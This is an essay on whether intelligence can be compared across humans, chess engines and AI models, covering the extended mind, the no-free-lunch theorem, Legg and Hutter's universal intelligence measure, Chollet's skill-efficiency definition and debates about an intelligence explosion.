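Barack and Jaegle warn against assuming that Fred would end up running the company if he and George were both raised from birth in George's world, because Fred's success depended on details of his own time. Only certain members of certain families could become apprentices, and an apprentice had to obey without question for many years. Fred's tolerance for failure might still help him in the year 3000, but his submissiveness and fine motor control might not.

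This is a good reason not to predict success in one world from success in another, but the comparison is still meaningful. Raising both babies in the same world would be a clear experiment, even if nobody can do it, and the result would be evidence about Fred and George.

The example also shows a problem with crediting the whole system. George's machines keep working when he isn't paying attention, only less efficiently. Suppose they make 1,000 parts a day with him and 950 without him, while Fred makes five axes a day and nobody makes any without him. George-in-context produces 200 times as much as Fred-in-context, but output would fall by only 5% without George and would stop entirely without Fred. These percentages don't measure intelligence either, since removing the battery also stops a flashlight from working. But to know what George can do, we have to separate his contribution from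 that of the machines.

Tasks depend on context as well. A mathematics exam with a calculator calls for different skills from the same exam without one, so Barack and Jaegle count them as different tasks. They also think nobody has a disposition to perform tasks in general. On their view, an IQ test measures how well people do on IQ tests in classroom-like settings, and only evidence can show whether the result predicts anything else.

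### The extended mind

Barack and Jaegle took the example of Otto from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had a twin with an identical brain but a notebook that listed the museum on 51st Street, the twin would walk to 51st Street.

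Clark and Chalmers propose a general principle that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of thinking. Their example is Tetris players who press a button to turn a shape because imagining the turn is slower. If a brain implant could turn an image of the shape as fast as the button does, Clark and Chalmers think its work would clearly count as thinking. The button does the same job, and excluding it just because it is outside the head would assume what is in dispute.

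One objection is that a person should be able to take her mind anywhere, while a notebook is easy to lose. Clark and Chalmers reply that the information only has to be available when she needs it. Otto always carries his notebook, and Inga's memory is also unavailable when she is asleep or drunk. They describe four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last is necessary.

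The extended mind thesis is about where thoughts and beliefs are located, while extended intelligence is about what has an ability. Manhattan's street grid isn't one of Otto's beliefs, because it stores nothing he has ever accepted, but Barack and Jaegle still include it in the system that navigates. Someone could therefore accept extended intelligence and also hold that all thinking happens in the brain.

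### Is a cause of thinking part of thinking?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means concluding that something is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. A nerve cell, for example, interacts closely with the muscle it controls but is not part of the muscle.

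Adams and Aizawa think we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive to decide what belongs to a mind. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this, but propose that cognitive processes must involve content that doesn't come from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, whereas a pattern of brain activity can mean "tree" without any such agreement. They add that tools work in too many different ways to be studied with the brain as a single subject. A DVD player and a camera, for example, both process information, but neither does it the way a brain does. They accept that a mind could extend beyond the head, but deny that ours do.

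In his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark argues that a notebook's inability to think doesn't show that it isn't part of Otto's mind, because a single brain cell can't think either. One cell in a monkey's visual system doesn't think there is a spiral in front of it, but it is still part of a system that sees. Clark also says that he and Chalmers never claimed that just any interaction with an object makes it part of the mind, which is why they spent so long on the conditions that Otto's notebook meets.

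Clark's reply answers the pencil joke, but philosophers still dispute which interactions are enough to make something part of the mind. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* argues that one thing can make up another over time, roughly as notes make up a tune. Otto's repeated use of his notebook could then be part of his remembering, although we would still need a way to tell which interactions are part of remembering and which only affect it.

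The proposal about content doesn't affect Barack and Jaegle, because they don't say that the street grid thinks. Their claim is about ability, and a chess engine can win games whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. But a version of the fallacy charge applies to them. They infer that the grid is part of what has the ability to navigate because Otto can't navigate without it. The plant that needs carbon dioxide shows that this kind of inference can fail. Since the specificity condition works poorly even for the notebook, they haven't shown that the inference succeeds here.

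### Rupert's embedded mind

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts most of the evidence about dependence but draws a more modest conclusion. On his view, which he calls embedded cognition, thinking relies very heavily on the surroundings, often in unexpected ways, but takes place in the organism. Suppose a man is alone in a room with his best friend. He can find her by looking for the only other thing that moves, without comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her face. On Rupert's view, the nearly empty room reduces the mental work he has to do but isn't part of his mind.

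Rupert also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of elderly people who cope at home but not in an institution, because familiar objects at home remind them to look after themselves. Dennett says that moving them out literally separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert finds the point about reminders sensible, and it gives a family reason to think carefully before moving a grandmother out of her house, whether or not those objects are part of her mind.

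According to Rupert, the fact that we can't understand thinking without its surroundings doesn't show that the surroundings are part of thinking. A historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, but that economy was not part of the invasion. When the extended and embedded views explain the same facts, Rupert prefers the embedded one because it requires less change to a successful science.

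He also uses telephone directory assistance to challenge Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Otto can easily call the operator, does so whenever he needs a number, and trusts the answer. If he didn't also need to have accepted the information in the past, he would already believe every listed phone number, which is absurd. But requiring past acceptance gives a special role to Otto's own conscious act, which fits better with the view that his mind is inside the organism and uses the notebook.

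In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) makes a positive case for the boundary. Psychologists find consistent patterns when they follow the same people through different materials and experiments. The best explanation is that each person carries a fairly stable cognitive system from one experiment to the next. We can then explain how this system uses Scrabble tiles or notebooks without adding a larger system that includes them. The chess memory experiments fit this account well, since the master carried his patterns in his own memory.

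To say what belongs to this system, Rupert asks which mechanisms regularly work together, in overlapping groups, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For example, when the mechanism that works out shapes from shading helps someone avoid an obstacle, the one that detects edges almost always helps too:

$$P(\text{edge detection} \mid \text{shape from shading}) \approx 1$$

A calculator would do badly by this standard because it helps with little besides sums. Another tool could in principle meet the standard, which doesn't require being inside the skull. But Rupert (2009), in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, argues that the integrated system most likely lies within the organism.

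Rupert therefore treats usefulness across many tasks as a reason to include something, whereas Barack and Jaegle treat it as a reason to exclude it. A notebook of street directions is part of the navigating system on their account, but would have little claim to be part of the mind on his. If Notto used the notebook for everything, both verdicts would tend to reverse. Rupert is asking what stays with a person from task to task, while Barack and Jaegle are asking what one type of task needs in particular, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. What stays with the agent matters more for comparing a human with a chess engine.

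### Comparing agents in the same surroundings

Even if an ability belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, we can compare different agents in the same surroundings, and repeat the comparison in many others. Let $a_A(t, e)$ be agent $A$'s score on task $t$ in surroundings $e$. The table gives two people's chances of reaching their destination within two hours, using invented numbers.

| | Manhattan, no notebook | Manhattan, with notebook | Woods, no phone |
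|---|---|---|---|
| Person with Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person with ordinary memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

Each row shows how much the surroundings matter to one person, and each column shows how much the person matters in one place. Barack and Jaegle themselves note that without Alzheimer's disease Wotto could learn to use bent twigs or the angle of the sun. The woods would be the same, so the improvement would come from him. No score in the table is due to a person alone, but a whole row describes what one person would do in each place, and that description stays true wherever the person is.

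The person with ordinary memory does better in every column, so we can call her the better navigator across these settings without deciding which setting matters most. Often, though, the order changes from column to column. Barack and Jaegle give an example in which A scores 1 on one task and 0 on another, while B scores 0.5 on both. If the first task has weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$, A's total is $w$ and B's is 0.5. A scores higher only if $w$ is more than 0.5, and we can't work out what $w$ should be from anything about A or B.

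Barack and Jaegle accept that agents can be compared on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context, provided the result is applied only to those tasks in that context. Their claim that intelligence is incomparable between agents is therefore weaker than it sounds. It rules out a single ranking for all purposes but allows any number of rankings for particular tasks and contexts.

A harder problem is that the same surroundings may suit one agent and not another. Barack and Jaegle point out that researchers long underrated animals by testing them in settings very unlike their own. People can fail a test on an unfamiliar computer screen that they would have passed by answering aloud, and the scores of AI models vary with the harness. A fairer method is to let each agent have the surroundings that suit it best for each task:

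$$b_A(t) = \max_e a_A(t, e)$$

As before, $e$ can't include anything that does the task for the agent, or George would get full credit for what his machines do. Nobody can test an agent in every possible setting, so it is much easier to show from a measured score that the agent can do something than that it can't.

### The chess engine in its context

A chess engine succeeds in a context that includes a computer, a power supply, the rules of chess, software that passes moves back and forth, and sometimes a person to move the pieces. On Barack and Jaegle's account, the engine together with the relevant parts of this context is intelligent at chess, just as a grandmaster is in her own context.

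The specificity condition doesn't clearly determine which parts of the setup belong to the system. Oxygen isn't part of Otto's system because he also needs it for all his other tasks. A chess engine has no other tasks, so it needs electricity only for chess, and the condition seems to make the power station part of its system. This is strange, but it doesn't change what the engine can do.

Extended intelligence doesn't widen the range of tasks the chess engine can do, because the engine and its setup, treated as one system, still can't play draughts. Barack and Jaegle describe an agent that can perform a large set of tasks in surroundings X and almost none in surroundings Y. They call the agent-in-X intelligent "without caveat" and say this is what people mean when they call the agent intelligent. A grandmaster and the office worker each have surroundings like X. The engine plays chess in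 some surroundings and does nothing useful in the rest, so $b(t)$ is close to zero for every task except chess.

Humans can also move from one context to another or change the one they are in. Barack and Jaegle add that an agent always does this from within some context, and that how easily it can do so depends on both the agent and its surroundings. A grandmaster who wants to play draughts needs someone to teach her or a book of rules. But she can go and find either one, which puts her in a context where she can do more. A chess engine can change the position on the board, but none of its moves would get it a book of rules.

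## Is there such a thing as general intelligence, and do humans have it?

Humans have general intelligence in the sense used here, which is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, though it is hard to say how much of it they have. Some AI researchers deny that anything has general intelligence, humans included. If they are right, everything is narrow to some degree, and a chess engine differs less from a grandmaster than its inability to play draughts suggests. But most of their arguments are about a much stronger ability, doing well in every possible environment, which humans clearly lack.

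### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical argument against general intelligence relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving them does better on average than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, about search, in 1997. François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion to conclude that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" (quoted in MIRI's reply). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) against any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers every task.

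A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose three light bulbs stand in a row, each either off (0) or on (1). You see the first two and have to predict the third. There are eight possibilities:

$$000,\ 001,\ 010,\ 011,\ 100,\ 101,\ 110,\ 111$$

The eight sequences form four pairs that differ only in the third bulb, such as 010 and 011. A rule that predicts the third bulb from the first two must make the same prediction for both members of a pair, so it is right exactly once per pair, or four times out of eight. This holds for "repeat the last value", "always say on" and any cleverer rule.

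If only 000 and 111 ever occur, "repeat the last value" is always right and "say the opposite" is always wrong. The first rule is right in only two of the other six cases, which would otherwise cancel its advantage, but its failures there don't matter if those cases never happen.

The theorem is therefore a poor argument against general intelligence, because it would rule out every difference in ability. If all eight cases were equally likely, a physicist would predict the third bulb no better than someone tossing a coin. She predicts many things in the real world much better than that, so real-world outcomes can't all be equally likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI's reply also quotes, calls the theorem trivial and says that using it to draw limits for AI is "not a promising sign".

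### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that our world is regular, so past events are a guide to future ones, even on the Moon. Some methods can therefore be more general than others, because they cope with more of the world's regularities. He illustrates this with a series of increasingly general methods for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased or follow a pattern.

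On the lowest rung is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}, \qquad P(\text{tails next}) = \frac{N+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Before the first toss, heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is (0 + 1)/(4 + 0 + 2), or 1/6. The rule will learn any bias, but it ignores the order of the tosses. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a 1/3 chance of heads every time, while a person soon spots the pattern.

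Solomonoff induction is at the top. It considers every computer program that could have produced the tosses so far. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in a program halves its weight, so shorter programs count for more. No real computer can run this method in full, but in theory it learns any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate.

The table shows roughly what probability each method gives to the toss that actually comes next, after many thousands of tosses.

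| | All heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeating; tails is next | Output of a short program that looks random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.73 for heads | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 or 0.27 |
| Laplace's rule | Nearly 1 | 0.67 | About 0.5 |
| A person | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | About 0.5 |
| Solomonoff induction | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Yudkowsky accepts that the more general methods do slightly worse if the tosses have no pattern at all. If a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with no pattern, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about 1/25 of the probability that a constant 50–50 guess gives it. But if the coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, compared with about 1 in $10^{301}$ for the constant guess.

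This answers the theorem, but it doesn't show how high humans rank at anything other than predicting coins. Chollet says that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus, and doubts that a newborn human brain could learn to run an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. He also expects that people at a control desk could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars.

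A large group achieved the Moon landing, so driving is better evidence about individuals. Our ancestors never controlled anything that moved at 100 kilometres an hour, but most adults can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Even so, engineers designed the pedals and steering wheel for human feet and hands.

### A score over every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the same preference for short programs to measure intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn their one-sentence definition into a formula:

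$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 12 bits to describe therefore counts a quarter as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally.

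Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. The highest score goes to AIXI, an imaginary agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans the best actions. Legg and Hutter are unsure how humans would score. Because much of the brain is there to process signals from human senses, they suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs.

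The weights overwhelmingly favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet those that take 100 or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. If chess takes 4,000 bits and a guessing game takes 20, the guessing game counts $2^{3980}$ times as much. Holding a conversation or mending a roof would presumably take far more bits than chess, so nearly everything people value would hardly count. $K$ also can't be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

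In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that the measure is too weak to describe even an insect. They object that a predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, while $\mu$ is static. This seems to misread Legg and Hutter's framework, in which $\mu$ gives the probability of each new input given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. One environment can therefore contain moving prey, changing weather and an agent that chooses where to look.

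Landgrebe and Smith's other objection is harder to answer. They argue that living surroundings keep producing new kinds of things and new ways for them to interact, so no fixed mathematical model can generate the erratic rewards that even a fruit fly gets. If so, Legg and Hutter's sum may leave out the world we live in. Legg and Hutter defend including only computable environments on the grounds that no known law of physics is impossible to compute. Landgrebe and Smith also concluded from their argument that machines would never sustain spontaneous human conversation, because past conversations aren't a representative sample of future ones. Language models have since come much closer to this than they thought possible, which counts against the argument.

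A more serious problem is that an agent's score depends on the programming language chosen, because the language affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, although they expect little effect for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that any strategy a computer can follow gets a score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some language, and that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum under some languages.

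We can take any strategy, such as Deep Blue's, extended to output something in every situation, and choose a language in which one particular environment has a very short program. In this environment, an agent that ever departs from the strategy gets no reward from then on. The environment carries most of the weight in the measure, so following the strategy is nearly the best any agent can do. Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective". Nobody would choose such a language except to make this point, but researchers haven't agreed on a principled way to exclude it.

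### How much do the weights matter?

Any single score for general intelligence needs weights. The scores below are invented.

| | Chess | Writing letters | Giving directions | Mending bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let chess have weight $w$, and let the other three share the rest equally. The totals for A and B are

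$$\text{A: } 0.9w + \frac{1-w}{3}(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1), \qquad \text{B: } w.$$

B is ahead only if $0.1w$ is greater than about $0.533(1-w)$, which means $w$ must be more than about 0.84. Someone who thinks chess matters as much as everything else put together would still rank A well above B. Only an odd choice of weights would reverse this, such as giving chess a little over half and bicycles all the rest.

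With equal weights, A and C both score exactly 0.625, so A ranks higher if chess gets slightly more weight, and C ranks higher if bicycles do. Comparing a human with a chess engine is like comparing A with B, only more lopsided. Comparing a human with a language model is more like comparing A with C.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues see two reasons why people call humans general. An ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. Humans as a whole can also specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both as circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it. Evolution shaped us for tasks that mattered to survival, and we don't notice the tasks we can't do. They think this evolutionary history also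 explains Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is harder for computers than chess is.

Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, who holds the human rating record in chess, as an example. They conclude that he is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards, because the best engines easily beat him and it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that does.

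They are right about how well he plays, but "good" usually involves a comparison. Stockfish lost its match against AlphaZero, but it would be strange to call Stockfish bad at chess. The example is also weak evidence about generality, which is the range of things someone can do. A decathlete would lose to the specialists in nearly every event and still be the better all-round athlete.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk said this line of argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he reasoned that a brain is like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

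Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. A rough count supports this. There are $2^{60}$ ways (about $10^{18}$) to answer 60 yes-or-no questions, and $2^{2^{60}}$ possible functions that assign a yes or no to each set of answers. A brain that stored $10^{15}$ bits (a generous guess) could represent at most $2^{10^{15}}$ of these functions, a negligible fraction.

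But the same count applies to any physical machine, and nearly all of these functions are patternless tables of yeses and noes that nobody needs to compute. Counting them all equally repeats the mistake in the no-free-lunch argument.

Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Apart from its limited memory, any laptop is a universal computer in Turing's sense, but a laptop that runs only Stockfish can do nothing except play chess. A person could even run Stockfish by hand, but at one position a minute, without breaks, Carlsen would need about 133 years to examine the 70 million positions that Stockfish examined each second in 2017. With unlimited time, a brain could do what Hassabis claims, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right about what it can do in practice. General intelligence lies between these two standards and depends on how many kinds of goals a person can reach in an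 ordinary life.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. This would be an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, and can also do useful things we can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is a reasonable goal, but deciding what counts as "important" brings back the problem of weights.

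They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no machine with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. That isn't a good reason to reject it, because the measure gives every agent a score and can rank them even if none comes near the maximum.

### Judging intelligence by how fast a system learns

By 2019, Chollet was willing to call human intelligence "general", though only in a limited sense. As Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, explains, Chollet's paper of that year defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some details, his formula averages the following over a chosen range of tasks:

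$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less starting knowledge and less practice to become skilled at tasks unlike those it has practised before. Suppose two players reach the same standard at chess, one after 20,000 games and the other after 44 million, the number AlphaZero trained on. Everything else being equal, the first is much more intelligent.

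Everything else is rarely equal, partly because humans depend on other people. A child who learns chess has a teacher and a book of openings that grandmasters worked out over centuries. The book gives her the results of thousands of games she never played. Under the definition, she gets credit for other people's work unless those games count as her experience, which would make her look less efficient.

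The same machine can score high on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and low by Chollet's definition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter say that if such a machine did well in a huge range of environments, they would call it intelligent and wouldn't care how it worked. It would score very low by Chollet's definition, because its builder supplied all the answers. Learning matters under both accounts, though. Slow learners score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure because they collect less reward while working out which actions produce it.

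Gurevich likes the idea of learning efficiency but finds the formal version unconvincing. Chollet measures the difficulty of generalising as one program length divided by another. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 0.01, close to the minimum. In a different programming language, both lengths might be greater by a million, and the difficulty would be

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}001}{1{,}000{,}100} \approx 0.9999,$$

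which is close to the maximum. The choice of language causes trouble here much as it does for Legg and Hutter. Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition. Valiant replied that "intelligence" is such a sprawling word that it is hard to argue for any one model of it, and that anyone who proposes a model should say what important phenomenon it captures.

Chollet's definition is useful even without the formula. He also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. The test assumes only basic knowledge that humans are born with or learn very early, such as the fact that the world contains separate objects. AI models now solve nearly all the puzzles in its first version. By Chollet's standard, how much intelligence this shows depends on how much they practiced on similar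 puzzles in training.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single number can capture general intelligence. They define it much as Legg and Hutter do, but point out that there are many possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give a very different figure.

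Chilson and Schwitzgebel also apply this to humans, who can reach their goals in only a small range of places. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, the Earth's crust or interstellar space. They think it would be unfair to put a language model's server in a desert without power and then call the model unintelligent, much as it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by how well we do in the sea. This is close to the human-dependence reply, but they don't use it to defend chess engines, which they say are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. Agents A and B show how both claims can be true, because a ranking can hold under nearly every choice of weights even if no choice is uniquely correct.

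Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a mind whose strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. They expect AI to be strange in this sense, combining superhuman insight with baffling mistakes. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but the error doesn't prove that the program is unintelligent in general. Humans fall for optical illusions, and those errors might look just as ridiculous to a creature that doesn't make them. Similarly, one brilliant performance doesn't show broad ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research in which language models scored above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this makes the models as generally intelligent as people.

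IQ tests show that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. The psychologist Richard Haier, whom Gurevich quotes, calls it "the most replicated finding in all of psychology". But *g* describes differences between people, so it doesn't show that people are good at a wide range of things. The correlation also need not hold for machines, since a pocket calculator is good at arithmetic but can't read.

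### Do specialists beat generalists?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more practical doubt in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He finds the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment. But he wonders whether a stronger result might be true, that any broad intelligence must perform much worse than a specialist. AI had mastered chess and *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, which he takes as a reason to think general intelligence is less feasible.

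To show what such a world could look like, he imagines a mind with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three. Suppose the following minds are equally hard to build:

| Abilities | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins, even though multiplying the abilities penalises any mind that is very weak at one of them. Connecting two specialists, (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5), would produce (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000, if they combined perfectly. Armstrong supposes instead that they interfere with each other and produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist had alone.

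Armstrong chose these numbers to show that specialists *might* win. He is still convinced that general intelligence is possible, but he doubts that humans have much of it. He argues that we would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program picked at random would do. A commenter replies that nothing with limited computing power could predict this. The commenter adds that humans have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced any specialist for them, which would be odd if specialists were so much better than a fairly general animal. Armstrong answers that this success took human society a long time, because people had to build on what earlier generations knew.

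An argument from Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) would support Armstrong's worry. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but many tasks draw on the same skill. Someone who learns to read can use that skill to study law, follow a recipe and assemble a wardrobe. Language models also gained many abilities from one course of training, though they still lose to chess engines at chess.

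### Which disagreements are about words?

If two sides agree on what each agent can do, how well, and after how much practice, but still argue, they are arguing about words. Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is like this. Both know that Carlsen would lose to Stockfish, that he could learn a new game, and that he can't learn every computable function, but they disagree about whether to call such a mind "general". Whether Block's table of replies would be intelligent is also mainly a question about the word. How much weight to give each ability depends instead on what people care about, so neither a definition nor an experiment can settle it.

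The disagreement about current AI is factual. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), LeCun suggested that today's language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Researchers can test how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, but they first have to agree on which problems count as unfamiliar.

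How far human learning extends beyond the tasks we evolved for is also a question of fact. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as a skill that many animals have but humans can't perform at a high level. They are right about the level, but some blind people have taught themselves to click their tongues and use the echoes to locate walls, doorways and parked cars.

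## Do surroundings limit what a more capable mind can achieve?

Surroundings limit what a mind can achieve, but how much depends on the task. If half of a job's time is spent waiting for something slow, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace. But when a computer can supply all the practice, as it can in Go, a program can overtake centuries of human effort in days. So ability's dependence on surroundings doesn't show that a better mind would gain little.

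In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argues that surroundings limit what a more capable mind can achieve. The explosion he disputes would begin with an AI only slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. Chollet replies that a clever person raised in the jungle achieves little, and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He thinks most problem-solving ability lies in civilisation, which includes books, computers and institutions as well as brains. When one part of that system improves, he argues, another part becomes a bottleneck that holds back the rest.

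Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's reply. His position requires "more intelligent" to be a meaningful term, and it can be one even if no single scale fits every mind. On that basis, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, though that doesn't mean one will happen.

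### Geniuses in the jungle and the patent office

"A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," Chollet writes. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

Chollet's jungle example shows that a good brain isn't enough, but not that a better brain would add little where the surroundings are good. The example would be consistent with a world where achievement equals ability multiplied by the quality of the surroundings. In the jungle, that quality would be close to zero, so even a genius would achieve almost nothing. In a university it would be high, and doubling someone's ability would double what she achieves.

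Chollet's evidence about IQ is more relevant, because very clever people do live in good surroundings. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time. He says Einstein might otherwise have remained a patent clerk, and that many people of similar ability may be in that position now. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who responded to the essay on his blog, agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. He cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in obscure clerical jobs.

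Yudkowsky's answer is that humans are too alike for their differences to set a limit. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. It probably contained no complex new machinery either. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each of which half the population carried. The chance of one person having all ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

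If the parts of a complex ability were each rare, the full set would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour those parts strongly, so complex abilities tend to be ones that nearly everybody has. Geniuses have much the same abilities as other people, but theirs work slightly better.

Yudkowsky's answer is a good reason not to treat the cleverest human as an upper bound, but it gives no evidence that returns to intelligence are large beyond the human range. Chollet's observation is still relevant because the explosion is supposed to start with a machine only slightly better than humans, and differences among humans are the best evidence available about what slightly better brains achieve. Those differences suggest that a small advantage in intelligence wouldn't be enough by itself.

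A machine might have other advantages. Barak points out that scientific discovery would accelerate if someone could simulate a larger and faster population of merely average humans. Yudkowsky adds that knowledge is easy to copy from one machine to another.

### Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too

Chollet says any individual intelligence is limited by its environment. Yudkowsky replies that this is equally true of chimpanzees, and it "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps". If dependence on surroundings prevented any mind from greatly exceeding ours, it would also have prevented human minds from greatly exceeding those of chimpanzees.

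The reply refutes the general inference, but the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the effects of a difference between brains may take a very long time to appear. Barak puts the age of our species at 200,000 years. For nearly all of that time people had no writing, let alone rockets, though their brains were much like ours. The human lead over chimpanzees grew enormous because each generation added to the tools and knowledge it inherited. So a difference between brains can have huge effects if it lets a species keep improving its surroundings.

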